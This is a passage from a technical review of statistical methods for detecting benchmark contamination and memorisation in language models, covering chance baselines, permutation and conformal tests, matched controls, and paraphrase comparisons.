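Scoring every order of the options takes a lot of computation when a question has many options, since ten options have 3.6 million orders. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) proposes scoring only two options at a time and flagging the question if the first two, in their published order, are the most probable pair. Ten options give 90 ordered pairs, so the nominal chance level is 1/90. With four options it is 1/12, which makes the test weaker than scoring all 24 orders, where the chance level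 is 1/24. The pairs also contain different words, so two short options may outscore the published pair even when the model has memorised it.

### Recognition quizzes and position bias

In a recognition quiz with k options, the nominal chance level is 1/k. Golchin and Surdeanu's quiz has five options, counting "none of these", so a model that guessed evenly would pick the original 20% of the time, but models favour some options over others.

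Golchin and Surdeanu first measure the model's preference for each position with a bias quiz, which leaves out the original and offers four rewordings as options A to D and "none of these" as E. On 100 items from AG News, a collection of news stories, GPT-4 chose A 29 times, E 71 times, and B, C and D never. The chance level is therefore about 29% if the original is always at A and close to zero if it is always at B, rather than the 20% expected from uniform random choice among five options.

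Their correction has three steps:

1. Find the positions among A to D that the model chose less often than one time in five in the bias quiz.
2. Put the original in each of those positions in turn, and take the highest score as the upper estimate of contamination.
3. Correct that score for chance with κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the score and p_e is how often the model chose the same position in the bias quiz. This gives the lower estimate.

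On AG News, GPT-4 chose the original text 88 times when it was in position B, 80 times in C and 75 times in D. Since p_e at B was zero, the estimates with and without correction for chance are both 88%. GPT-4 still never chose B when a fresh rewording replaced the original there. For GPT-3.5 on a set of film reviews, the corrected and uncorrected estimates were 46% and 55%, which implies a p_e of 16%: (0.55 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) = 0.46.

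The bias quiz contains no originals, so it cannot show how often a model would pick an original it had never seen. Golchin and Surdeanu tested this separately by training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on parts of two datasets newer than either model. When that training included none of the quiz items, the models picked the original 2% to 5% of the time. The upper estimates were 47% to 49% when it included half of the items, and 70% to 87% when it included all of them.

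The measured chance level was far below the nominal 20%, and using the nominal figure would have lost most of the test's power. If a clean model picks the original 3% of the time and the model under test picks it 12 times in 100, the result is below the 20% baseline, but a clean model would score that high only about one time in 20,000. A small bias remains in the other direction because the upper estimate is the best of several attempts. For example, a clean model with a 4% rate at each of three positions will average nearly 6% at its best one.

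A simpler remedy is to put the original in a random position for each item. If the model chooses position j with probability q_j regardless of what is there, and the original is equally likely to be in any of k positions, the chance of a match is Σ q_j × (1/k) = 1/k, because the q_j add up to 1. Position bias can't change this chance level, but it reduces the test's power. A model that always answers A scores 1/k even if it has memorised every item. A "none of these" option needs separate treatment because it is never the original. With GPT-4's 71% preference for E, the chance level under shuffling would be (1 − 0.71)/4, or about 7%.

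Shuffling makes 1/k the right baseline for a model that ignores the content of the options, but a model that reads them may do much better without any memorisation. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a check on legal multiple-choice benchmarks in which a model sees the four options in eight random orders, without the question. Random guessing would be expected to get all eight right for about 0.2 items in the entire collection, but the model did so for 1,419. Some of these answers may come from memory, but correct options often differ from wrong ones in length or precision, and a model can use these differences to answer a question it has never seen.

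#### Stronger baselines for tables of data

Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, built quizzes from public tabular datasets such as the Titanic passenger list. In one task the model filled in missing cells by choosing among five options, and in the other it picked the genuine row from five. They compared the model with three baselines: guessing at random, always choosing the option whose values are most common in the dataset, and choosing at random with more common values given a higher probability.

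Since the model and the baseline answer the same questions, Silvestri and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores questions that both get right or both get wrong. If the two are equally good, each remaining question is equally likely to favour either. Suppose the model alone is right on 60 questions and the baseline alone on 30. The p-value is the chance of at least 60 heads in 90 fair coin tosses, about 0.001. Pairing helps when a question is easy for both, but not when the baseline is random guessing. A simulated guesser only adds random variation to the comparison, so a binomial test against exactly 20% would be more precise.

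The framework flagged four of eight public datasets. Its verdict depends only on beating random guessing, not the stronger baselines, so it is hard to accept as evidence of contamination. Silvestri and colleagues also made fake rows by drawing each column's values independently, so no model could have memorised them as rows. On the Titanic data, Mistral-7B filled in 32% of the real rows correctly and 33% of the fake ones, both significantly above random guessing. On Adult, a set of census records, accuracy on real rows reached 72%, but no model significantly beat either of the baselines that use common values. Silvestri and colleagues acknowledge that beating only the random baseline is weaker evidence. For a claim about memorised rows, the stronger baselines should decide the verdict, though even these don't account for what a model can infer from the rest of the row, such as a likely age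 from a level of education.

### Swapping training and held-out data

The last symmetry is between items that a developer used and items that it could equally well have used. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, apply it to image generators. Their swap test takes a set of generated images, m training images, and m held-out images from the same source. It computes a statistic S that measures how much more the generated images resemble the training set than the held-out set. It then pools the 2m real images, relabels a random half of them as "training", and computes S again, repeating this B times. The p-value is

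p = (1 + number of relabellings with S at least as high as the original) / (B + 1).

If the real images are exchangeable given the generated ones, the true labelling is one more random labelling and the ranking argument applies, so the test is exact for any statistic and any sample size. For a model that has not memorised, splitting one pool of images at random into training and held-out sets guarantees exchangeability.

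Majhi and Bagchi contrast this with a data-copying test that Meehan and colleagues published in 2020. The older test measures how far generated images and held-out images lie from the training set, and reports copying if the generated ones tend to be closer. Its null hypothesis is that a generated image and a held-out image are equally likely to be the closer of the two. A model can violate this without copying, by producing only typical images, which are close to images in general.

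The older test can detect copying where there is none, as a toy example shows. The data are 200 training points and 200 held-out points from a ten-dimensional normal distribution. The model never sees the training points and draws from a narrower normal distribution with the same centre. Its points are on average 1.77 from the nearest training point, compared with 2.14 for the held-out points. The older test therefore indicates copying, at 9.8 standard deviations. The swap test gives p = 0.91, because the model's points are just as close to the held-out data as to the training data. When a different model copied a fifth of its points from the training set, both tests detected it.

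Majhi and Bagchi then compared the tests on 29 real generators, most of which they had trained on between 50 and 50,000 small photographs. They drew 500 images from each diffusion model (which generates images by removing noise step by step) and counted an image as a copy if it was much closer to a training image than real images usually are to each other. Four generators copied heavily, with copies making up at least a fifth of each one's images. Another 24 copied essentially nothing, at most six images each. Majhi and Bagchi set aside the remaining generator, a borderline case with 24 copies. These are the results at the 5% level, with held-out images from a random split where one was available.

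| Statistic | Baseline | Copying generators flagged (of 4) | Non-copying generators flagged (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-copying statistic | Standard bell curve | 4 | 10 |
| Data-copying statistic | Relabelling | 4 | 5 |
| Share of generated images whose nearest real image is a training image | Relabelling | 4 | 7 |
| Number of near-copies of training images, minus near-copies of held-out images | Relabelling | 4 | 0 |

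Relabelling halved the number of times the data-copying statistic wrongly indicated copying, but five or seven flags out of 24 is still far more than the one or so that a 5% test should produce by chance. The extra flags come from overfitting, not from errors in the p-value. An overfitted model produces images slightly closer to its training images than to comparable held-out ones, without reproducing any of them. Its output depends on which images it trained on, so the null hypothesis is false and the test correctly rejects it, but the rejection does not prove copying.

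A test for copying in particular needs a statistic that responds only to near-duplicates, such as the count in the last row. This also improves power. When Majhi and Bagchi planted ten copies among 500 images from a model that copied nothing, the count detected them in all five trials, whereas the nearest-image statistic needed about 50 copies.

The swap test is exact only if the two sets of real items are exchangeable, and outsiders rarely have a random split. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) reports an exact permutation test on two sets of text from different collections. The test passed its checks on false-positive rate, but a classifier that used only the text, not the model, separated the sets far too well for exchangeable sets. All six versions therefore failed the paper's validity checks.

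*Excess Separability* (2026) proposes that benchmark creators withhold a random share of the questions at release and later share them with testers who agree not to redistribute them. A tester could then relabel published and withheld questions as Majhi and Bagchi relabel images. ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU have no such reserve, so anyone who tests a model on them has to write new questions and show that they are comparable to the published ones.

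## Thresholds set on comparable text the model never saw

When a text has no random choice or symmetry from which to calculate a chance level, the tester can score similar text that the model never saw to find out how high unseen text tends to score. These scores give a baseline for the matched-control null. The method works with almost any score, but its reliability depends on how closely the controls match the items under test, and poor matches have undermined a good deal of published work.

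### The conformal test

Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a test with a false-positive rate that the tester chooses in advance. They call it a conformal test, after a family of statistical methods that judge a new case by its rank among known ones. It has five steps:

1. Choose a target false-positive rate α and fix the whole scoring procedure, including the prompts and the decoder.
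2. Collect N matched controls by the same rule as the items under test, with the same source, format and length, but from text outside the training data.
3. Score the controls and the items in exactly the same way.
4. For each item, compute p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1).
5. Claim memorisation if p ≤ α, and otherwise make no claim.

If a text was not in the training data and is of the same kind as the N controls, its score ranks in the top K of the N + 1 scores with probability at most K/(N + 1). This follows from the same ranking argument as for random identifiers.

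Step 5 is equivalent to setting a threshold. Let K be α(N + 1), rounded down. The test flags an item if it scores strictly above the Kth-highest control score. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, α(N + 1) is 5.001, so K is 5 and the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. If only four controls score at least as high as an item, its p-value is 5/5,001, just under 0.1%, and the test flags it. An item that ties with the fifth control has a p-value of 6/5,001, or 0.12%, so it is not flagged. As with shuffles, the number of controls limits how small p can be, and a target of 0.1% needs at least 999 controls.

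The certified rate is an average over all the sets of controls that the tester might have drawn. In any one draw, the fifth-highest score may be unusually low or high. If the scores are independent, the share of all comparable unseen text that lies above the threshold follows a Beta(5, 4,996) distribution. Its mean is 0.1%, but the middle 95% of draws give shares from 0.032% to 0.205%, and 44% of draws give a share above the certified rate. A tester with one draw can say with 95% confidence only that the share is at most 0.18%. Ten times as many controls, with the fiftieth-highest as the threshold, would narrow the 95% range to between about 0.07% and 0.13%. (These are all rates over items for one fixed model, so they do not answer Zhang and colleagues' objection about a single chosen text.)

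The comparison also reveals procedures that succeed on almost any text. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a text counts as memorised if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. With a slightly relaxed version of this criterion, Cooper and colleagues used a 14-token prompt to get Llama 2 13B to produce a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also used a 22-token prompt to get a 23-token remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training cutoff. Success with this procedure is therefore not evidence that the model memorised the Gretzky line, although it may well have done so.

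### Short and long endings on Wikipedia

To measure how much difference a baseline makes, Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, whose developer published its training data. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the model's cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They prompted the model with 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 10 or the next 50 when it always chose the most probable token.

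The model reproduced 7.54% of the 10-token endings from its training data. It also reproduced 91 of the 5,000 endings it had never seen, which gives a certified false-positive rate of 92/5,001, or 1.84%. That is about a quarter of the rate for training passages, so testing only training passages would overstate memorisation. With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% for training passages and 0.04% for controls. The control rate comes from a single reproduced passage, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

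Shorter endings are even weaker evidence of memorisation. When the ending was a single token, the model got it right for 65% of training passages and 58% of controls.

Exact reproduction gives only a yes or a no, so the tester cannot adjust the threshold. The probability the model assigns to the ending is a finer score, and the tester can set a threshold anywhere on it. For a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold was the probability of the fifth-highest control. This was 0.95 for 10-token endings, so the test flags a short ending only if the model assigns it a very high probability. For 50-token endings, the threshold was 0.0000089. The test flagged about 1.2% of training passages with short endings and 2.7% with long endings, even though the model reproduced the long endings only a tenth as often. The probability score also flagged nearly four times as many 50-token endings as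 exact reproduction did.

Cooper and colleagues subtract the certified rate from the share of training passages flagged and call the result the calibrated memorisation rate. Here it is 1.06% for short endings and 2.64% for long ones. It is a lower bound, since a memorised passage may still score below the threshold. The rate also allows a fair comparison between model sizes, because each model gets its own threshold. Larger models predict all text better, which raises their thresholds too. In a separate run with 50-token endings, the rate was 2.74% for the 7B version of OLMo 2, 3.68% for the 13B and 3.70% for the 32B.

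### One book against another

A single book is not a random sample, so Cooper and colleagues use a different method for books. For each of four authors, they took one book from Llama 3.1's training data and one published after the cutoff. They scored every overlapping 50-token passage in each book, then set the threshold for the older book at the newer book's highest score, rounded up to the next power of ten.

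For the 70B model, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. *The Da Vinci Code* had the largest share of its text in passages above the threshold, at 68.5%. For *The Hunger Games* the share was 53.3%, and for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* it was 31.3%. In Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, which was also in the training data, only one passage was above the threshold.

These results have no false-positive rate because a book's overlapping passages are not independent draws. Treating each book as the unit leaves only one control, so the smallest possible p-value is (1 + 0)/(1 + 1), or 1/2. The evidence is the size of the gap between the two books. When Cooper and colleagues raised each threshold by a factor of 100,000, passages above it still covered 46.4% of *The Hunger Games*. It is hard to see how a difference in style between two books in the same series would produce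 such a gap, but nobody knows how often it would.

The newer book also needs cleaning. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, quotes that book and repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model certainly saw in training. Cooper and colleagues removed such passages after checking each one by hand. They left the older books untouched, so a poem or speech that an older book quotes can count towards its memorised share even if the model learned it elsewhere. This matters for a claim that the developer trained on the book, but hardly affects a claim that the model has memorised the words.

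### Completion tests on new competition problems

*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measures how often the completion test that Wu and colleagues used on Qwen2.5-Math flags problems a model cannot have seen.

Anand tested seven open models from four families on MATH-500. The controls were 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, but the 2025 problems are older than the three Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models, which may have seen them in training. Anand gave each model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a problem's words and checked whether the continuation was an exact match and whether it scored at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

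The number of words left to complete made a large difference. These are the shares of MATH-500 problems that ROUGE-L flagged at a 60% prefix, for the larger model in each family.

| Model | 8 words or fewer left | 9 to 14 | 15 to 24 | 25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.5% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 5.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15.7% | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 17.4% | 8.0% | 2.9% | 0% |
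| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 11.8% | 9.3% | 3.8% | 0% |

Across the seven models, between 49% and 73% of flags came from problems with at most eight words left to complete. This alone doesn't prove the flags false, because a long memorised ending is also harder to reproduce than a short one. The AIME problems are more direct evidence. No model reproduced the ending of any of them exactly at prefixes of 40% or 60%. At 80%, models did so in 8.6% of the 420 combinations of model and problem, and in 6.2% of the combinations with 2026 problems. The ROUGE-L rule flagged 2.1% of all combinations at a 60% prefix and 13.1% at 80%. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and an 80% prefix can leave only that to complete.

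Anand gives a 95% interval of 0% to 0.9% for exact matches at the shorter prefixes. The interval treats the 420 combinations as independent, although they involve only 60 problems and several models are likely to match the same predictable ending. If the models always succeeded or failed together, zero matches in 60 problems would be compatible with a rate of up to about 5%. Even a rate of 5% could not explain the 54.6% that Wu and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with exact matching at a 60% prefix, and Anand does not dispute their finding.

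#### Predictable for one problem at a time

Anand registered four hypotheses before the main experiment. The one that failed was that stock phrases shared by many problems would explain at least 30% of the flags. This had seemed plausible because "Express your answer as a common fraction" occurs 6,519 times in OLMo 2's training data. Anand compared each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length and kept a flag only if the continuation matched the true ending better than it matched 99% of the others. This removed 21% of the 384 flags. Most of the remaining flags came from something specific to the problem, such as a final phrase that restates a quantity defined earlier.

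Controls matched on style and length give the right false-positive rate on average, but the false positives will fall mainly on the few items whose endings are easy to guess.

Anand compares models on the same problem. A flag counts as specific to a model if that model's ROUGE-L score is at least 0.75 and the median score of models from other families is below 0.5. At a 60% prefix, this cut the share of MATH-500 problems flagged from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo 3. Qwen2.5-7B's model-specific rate was also steady across prefix lengths, at 9.8%, 11.4% and 12.0%, while its raw flag rate rose from 13.0% to 35.8%. The comparison excludes problems whose endings any competent model can guess. It also excludes problems that most developers trained on, so it cannot detect a leak that all the models share.

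#### Models that the test passed

Two of the seven models started as versions of Qwen2.5-Math and were then distilled, meaning they were trained on another model's outputs. The 7B one started from the model that completed 54.6% of MATH-500 for Wu and colleagues. After distillation, it completed 2.6% exactly at the same prefix, and flags specific to the two distilled models never exceeded 3.4% at any prefix. Further training seems to have stopped the models from reciting problems, but it is unknown whether it also removed the advantage of having seen them. Anand presents this as consistent with a missed case, not as proof of one.

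Olmo 3's results also suggest that these flags can be unrelated to exposure. Its training data has no search index, so Anand searched the training data of its predecessor, OLMo 2, and a large collection of web text for 15-word strings from the problems. Olmo 3 was flagged on one of the 28 problems found in the web text and on 16 of the 163 found in neither source. Anand recommends leaving at least 15 words to complete, using prefixes of at most 60% of the problem, and treating a clean result as weak evidence.

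### Differences that a classifier can find without the model

Text written after a model's training cutoff is a convenient control, but its wording and content can reveal its date. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, checked eight datasets used to evaluate membership tests. For each, they built a "blind" method that tries to separate members from non-members without consulting any model. If the two groups differ only in membership, a blind method can do no better than chance. On all eight datasets, the blind method did better than the best published result from a test that used the model.

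The table lists five of them. Each figure is the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 5% for WikiMIA and 1% for the others.

| Dataset | What gave members away | Blind method | Best test using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia events) | Years and other words | 94.7% | 43.2% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Format of the header | 55.1% | 18.8% |
| arXiv, all years against one month | Years in the citations | 10.6% | 5.9% |
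| LAION-MI (image captions) | Characters that a translation program never outputs | 8.9% | 2.5% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Topical words | 2.7% | 2.5% |

Some of the clues that distinguish members from non-members are very small. Both groups in the Gutenberg dataset contained only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg had at some point changed the links in its header from ".htm" to ".html", and the members were the books it had added earlier. In the caption dataset, the non-members were translations into English, selected so that a classifier had difficulty telling the groups apart on average, but unusual captions still identified members.

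The last row of the table shows a smaller problem than the others. Chance would give 1%, so 2.7% is a weak signal. Comparing neighbouring months removes most of the difference but can't remove all of it. For example, papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4", which came out in March, or a label from a conference with a March deadline.

When a blind method beats a membership test, the test may still have learned something from the model, but nobody can tell how much of its result came from the model and how much from the dates. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained a classifier on word counts alone and found an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, 0.94 on a set of copyrighted books and 0.69 on arXiv papers. On randomly chosen training and test documents from the Pile, a public collection of training text, the same classifier's AUC was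 between 0.48 and 0.55. They then ran a range of published membership tests, including five recent ones, on a lightly cleaned version of that random split, against a model with 6.9 billion parameters. None did significantly better than guessing.

Any tester with a set of controls can use the same classifier to check how well they match the items under test. If it can tell the two sets apart by their words, the match is poor. The match may still be poor when the classifier fails to separate them, because word counts miss many differences that a language model would detect.

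### Which way bad controls push the result

Controls that are harder to predict than the items would be if unseen make the threshold too low, and so inflate the number of flags. New events, new vocabulary and new formatting all tend to do this. The effect is strongest at the strict thresholds that careful testers prefer. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and the controls average half a standard deviation too low. A threshold meant to give 5% false positives will actually give about 12.6%, two and a half times as many. One meant to give 0.1% will give about 0.48%, nearly five times as many. (Controls that are easier to predict than the items push the other way.)

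Controls that the model has seen make the threshold too high and hide memorisation. A recent Wikipedia entry may reuse older text, and a recent novel may quote an old poem. In the OLMo 2 experiment, Cooper and colleagues found 12 such passages among their 5,000 controls, ten of which had scores among the highest. When the single highest control set the threshold, the calibrated memorisation rate for 50-token endings was 0.44%, and it rose to 3.06% after they removed the 12. These 12 controls, about one in 400, had therefore hidden six-sevenths of the memorisation that the test could otherwise detect. With the fifth-highest control as the threshold, the rate was 2.64% even before they removed any controls. Using a large pool and setting the threshold a few places below the top therefore gives some protection against bad controls that the tester fails to find.

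Near-duplicates cause the same problem even in a random split. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) gives two possible reasons why membership tests do so poorly on language models: large-scale training leaves little trace of any one text, and non-members are similar to members. In the Pile, an average of 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a held-out Wikipedia article also occur in the training data. For GitHub code, the average is 76.9%.

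Deleting the controls that overlap most can introduce the opposite error. Meeus and colleagues examined a version of the Pile split that excluded held-out texts sharing more than 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. Their word-count classifier could now separate members from non-members, with an AUC of 0.73 for arXiv papers and 0.86 for GitHub code, because the remaining non-members were unusual. Such controls are likely to be harder to predict, so a threshold set on them would flag too many texts as memorised. Removing only texts with more than 80% overlap in 13-word sequences left the AUC near 0.5 for everything except GitHub code, where it was 0.68.

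### Tests of a whole dataset

Small differences between the controls and the items matter even more when a test pools evidence from many texts. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposed such a test for cases where, say, a writer suspects that a developer trained a model on their manuscripts. A trusted third party with access to the model's probabilities compares a suspect set, such as the published manuscripts, with a held-out set of similar texts that the model never saw.

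The tester divides the suspect set and the held-out set in half and computes many membership scores for every text. On one half of each, the tester fits a simple regression to find the combination of scores that best separates the suspect texts from the held-out ones. On the other half, the tester runs a one-sided t-test of whether the suspect texts look more like training data on that combination. This gives a single p-value for the dataset, and under the original method the tester reports training if it is below 0.1. The p-value is valid only if the held-out set comes from the same distribution as the suspect set.

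Pooling makes the test powerful, but also very sensitive to a poor match between the two sets. With 1,000 texts on each side of the t-test, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.045 standard deviations, so a true difference of 0.06 standard deviations is enough to push the p-value below 0.1 about half the time. A difference that size corresponds to an AUC of about 0.52, which a tester could easily mistake for chance when checking the match with a word-count classifier. The regression is fitted to whatever separates the two sets, so it will pick up differences in style as readily as differences in membership.

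*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested this method and two others on 25 models. One alternative, post-hoc dataset inference, is for testers who have no held-out set. It trains a small model to write new endings for the suspect texts and uses these as controls. It then tests whether membership scores help to distinguish real endings from synthetic ones, compared with using the text alone.

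The other alternative, CoDeC, needs no controls. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) measures the probability a model assigns to each item, first alone and then after another example from the same dataset. An example usually helps with unfamiliar data, because it shows the format and vocabulary. If the model has already memorised the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt recall. The CoDeC score is the share of items whose probability falls when the example is added. The reliability study counts a score above 0.8 as contamination, one below 0.6 as no contamination, and anything between as inconclusive.

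Only 201 of the study's 335 verdicts (60%) were correct. The next table gives the number correct in two parts of the study. One part tested Pythia models of four sizes on training and test portions of four collections within the Pile. The other tested OLMo 2 models of three sizes on the training and test questions of three benchmarks. The last row, which is not from the study, shows how many verdicts a tester would get right by always answering "not in the training data".

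| Method | Pythia on the Pile (of 32) | OLMo 2 on benchmarks (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 28 | 12 |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 12 | 13 (3 not run) |
| CoDeC | 16 | 9 |
| Always "not in the training data" | 16 | 15 |

#### When the splits differ

Dataset inference did well on the Pile, where the training and test sets come from a random split. Its only errors were on the subset from Common Crawl, a general collection of web pages, where it failed to detect the training text at all four model sizes, with p-values of 0.95 or more.

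The benchmarks have no such guarantee. OLMo 2's developer trained it on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and dataset inference correctly detected this at all three model sizes. But it also flagged the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test, at all three sizes. Zarzecki and colleagues say that OLMo 2 was trained on neither. If they are right, these six results are false positives, probably because the training questions differ from the test questions in difficulty, style or construction. Adding more questions would not fix this, since a larger sample only strengthens the evidence that the two sets differ.

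The method also failed to detect the training questions of MedQA, a medical benchmark, in any of the seven medical models tested.

Synthetic controls did not solve the problem with 2,000 documents per collection. A classifier that saw only the text could separate real endings from synthetic ones with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.90, which left little for the membership scores to add. The test also wrongly flagged unseen Hacker News posts at all four model sizes. When Zarzecki and colleagues used endings from a generator trained on nearly the full collections, the text-only AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. A benchmark of a few thousand questions is too small to train a generator of that quality.

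#### When the model grows

CoDeC gave different results for models of different sizes that had trained on the same questions. All three OLMo 2 models had trained on GSM8K's training questions. These questions scored 0.86 for the 1B model, 0.56 for the 7B model and 0.17 for the 13B model, so a tester would have found contamination in the smallest model and none in the other two. The test questions, which the developer had held back, scored above 0.8 for the two smaller models and between 0.6 and 0.8 for the largest. The training questions therefore looked less contaminated than the test questions for the 7B and 13B models. One possible reason the training questions' score fell with model size is that larger models make better use of an example, whether or not they have trained on the dataset, but the study does not test this.

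These results seem to conflict with the original evaluation, in which CoDeC separated datasets in the training data from datasets published later with an AUC of 99.9%, but the two studies tested different things. Zawalski and colleagues compared whole datasets of different kinds, and they acknowledge that training on closely related data can raise the score, so a high value doesn't prove that the dataset itself was in the training data. The reliability study found similarly high scores for seen and unseen text in the Common Crawl portion of the Pile, with 0.86 to 0.88 for training text and 0.84 to 0.86 for test text. CoDeC seems to measure whether a model is familiar with a kind of text, and a random split can't test that because both sides contain the same kind.

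The score also lacks a fixed chance level. An untrained model scores about 50%, because adding an example changes its predictions at random. A trained model may score from 0% to 60% on most datasets it has never seen. Zawalski and colleagues warn that a score near 50% on a varied dataset is not a sign of contamination. The cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.8 are therefore rules of thumb with no associated false-positive rate.

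Zarzecki and colleagues suggest running CoDeC on many models with the same dataset and looking for outliers. They compared three families of open models from commercial developers in this way, using both CoDeC and dataset inference. Google's Gemma 3 had consistently lower CoDeC scores than Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2, and was the only family that dataset inference did not flag on GSM8K's training questions. All three families were tested on the same questions, so a difference between the training and test splits cannot by itself explain why one family's results differed. Zarzecki and colleagues infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on those questions. The missed medical benchmark is a reason to treat that conclusion as tentative.

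## Baselines from rewritten questions and from other models

A test of the no-gap null compares a model's accuracy on a benchmark with its accuracy on reference questions. It needs only the model's answers, so it works even on commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable. The p-value is easy to compute, but it is much more difficult to show that the reference questions are no harder than the originals.

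The null covers every gap of zero or less, because a better score on the reference questions is no evidence that a model memorised the originals. Testers calculate the p-value at zero, the value within the null that makes a positive observed gap most likely.

### Five hundred pairs

Suppose a tester rewrites each of 500 benchmark questions once, and a model answers all 1,000 questions with these results.

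| | Rewritten form right | Rewritten form wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original form right | 300 | 70 |
| Original form wrong | 45 | 85 |

The model's accuracy is 74% on the original questions and 69% on the rewrites, a gap of 5 points. Of the 500 pairs, 385 have the same result in both forms and don't affect the gap. The model answers only the original correctly in 70 pairs and only the rewrite correctly in 45, so the gap is (70 − 45)/500.

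McNemar's test, which Silvestri and colleagues used to compare models with guessing strategies, treats the other 115 pairs as coin tosses. The model solved b = 70 of them only in the original form and c = 45 only in the rewritten form. If the true gap is zero, b follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 57.5 and a standard deviation of √115/2, or about 5.4. The one-sided p-value, which is the probability that b is at least 70, is then about 0.013.

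Software often reports the two-sided p-value, which is twice as large. Some studies, such as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), use a large-sample version that compares (b − c)²/(b + c), here 5.4, with a chi-squared distribution. That version would give a one-sided p-value of 0.010.

Pairing the two sets of answers by question reduces the standard error from 2.9 points to 2.1, because a question that is hard in one form is usually hard in the other. Treating the sets as independent samples would give the larger standard error and a p-value of 0.04.

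McNemar's test gives no interval for the size of the gap, but a paired bootstrap does:

1. Give each question a difference d, which is 1 if the model solved only the original, −1 if it solved only the rewrite, and 0 otherwise. (If a question has several rewrites, d is the original's result minus their average.)
2. Draw 500 questions at random from the 500, with replacement, keeping each question's answers together, and average their values of d.
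3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

In the example, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 9.2 points, and about 1% of the averages are zero or lower, which roughly agrees with McNemar's test. If questions come in related groups, the tester should draw whole groups. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write programs that look for security flaws in code, resamples tasks in this way. It also sets a margin of ±5 points in advance and treats an effect as small only if the entire interval lies inside it. The example's interval extends beyond that margin, so the true gap could be well above 5 points.

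### The same gap without contamination

Neither calculation tests whether the model was trained on the benchmark. Suppose the model has never seen it, and that chance differences in wording lead it to solve 45 questions only in the original form and another 45 only in the rewritten form. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports many cases in which a model failed the original question but answered a paraphrase correctly, which memorising the original cannot explain. Now suppose that 25 of the rewrites, or one in twenty, lost a detail or became ambiguous, and that the model fails these although it solved the originals. The counts are again 70 and 45, and the p-value is again 0.013.

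Language models write most reference questions, and they can easily make that many errors. In *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a manual check of 50 paraphrases from each of three models found that 96% of the best model's paraphrases kept the original meaning, compared with only 78% and 62% for the other two.

As with dataset inference, adding questions makes the problem worse. If the rewrites are 2 points harder and the model's answers differ as often as in the example, a test at the 5% level flags a clean model about 23% of the time with 500 pairs and about 90% of the time with 5,000.

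Some studies treat any sensitivity to wording as evidence of contamination. *SPENCE* (2026) tests models that turn questions into database queries. Its null hypothesis, labelled "no contamination / robust generalization", is that paraphrasing leaves accuracy unchanged. But an uncontaminated model would also violate this null if it were less accurate on awkwardly worded paraphrases.

If many models score lower on rewritten questions, that is a reason to suspect the new questions are harder. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models paraphrased versions of six benchmarks. Scores fell significantly, but the models' ranking stayed fairly stable. This would happen if the paraphrases were harder for every model, or if all the models had memorised the originals to a similar extent. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*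 (2026) reports larger drops for two recent models on 89 coding tasks with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper presents this as a sign of overfitting to the benchmark. That may be right, but the two drops differ by only 2.5 percentage points, and harder tasks would also produce similar drops.

*RIDE* (2025) tries to rule out difficulty as the reason models do worse on its rewritten mathematics problems. It sorts the questions into easy, medium and hard by how ten models did on the originals, finds similar drops in all three groups, and concludes that difficulty is not responsible. This doesn't follow, because the groups differ in how hard the originals are, and the rewriting could have made the questions in each group harder by about the same amount.

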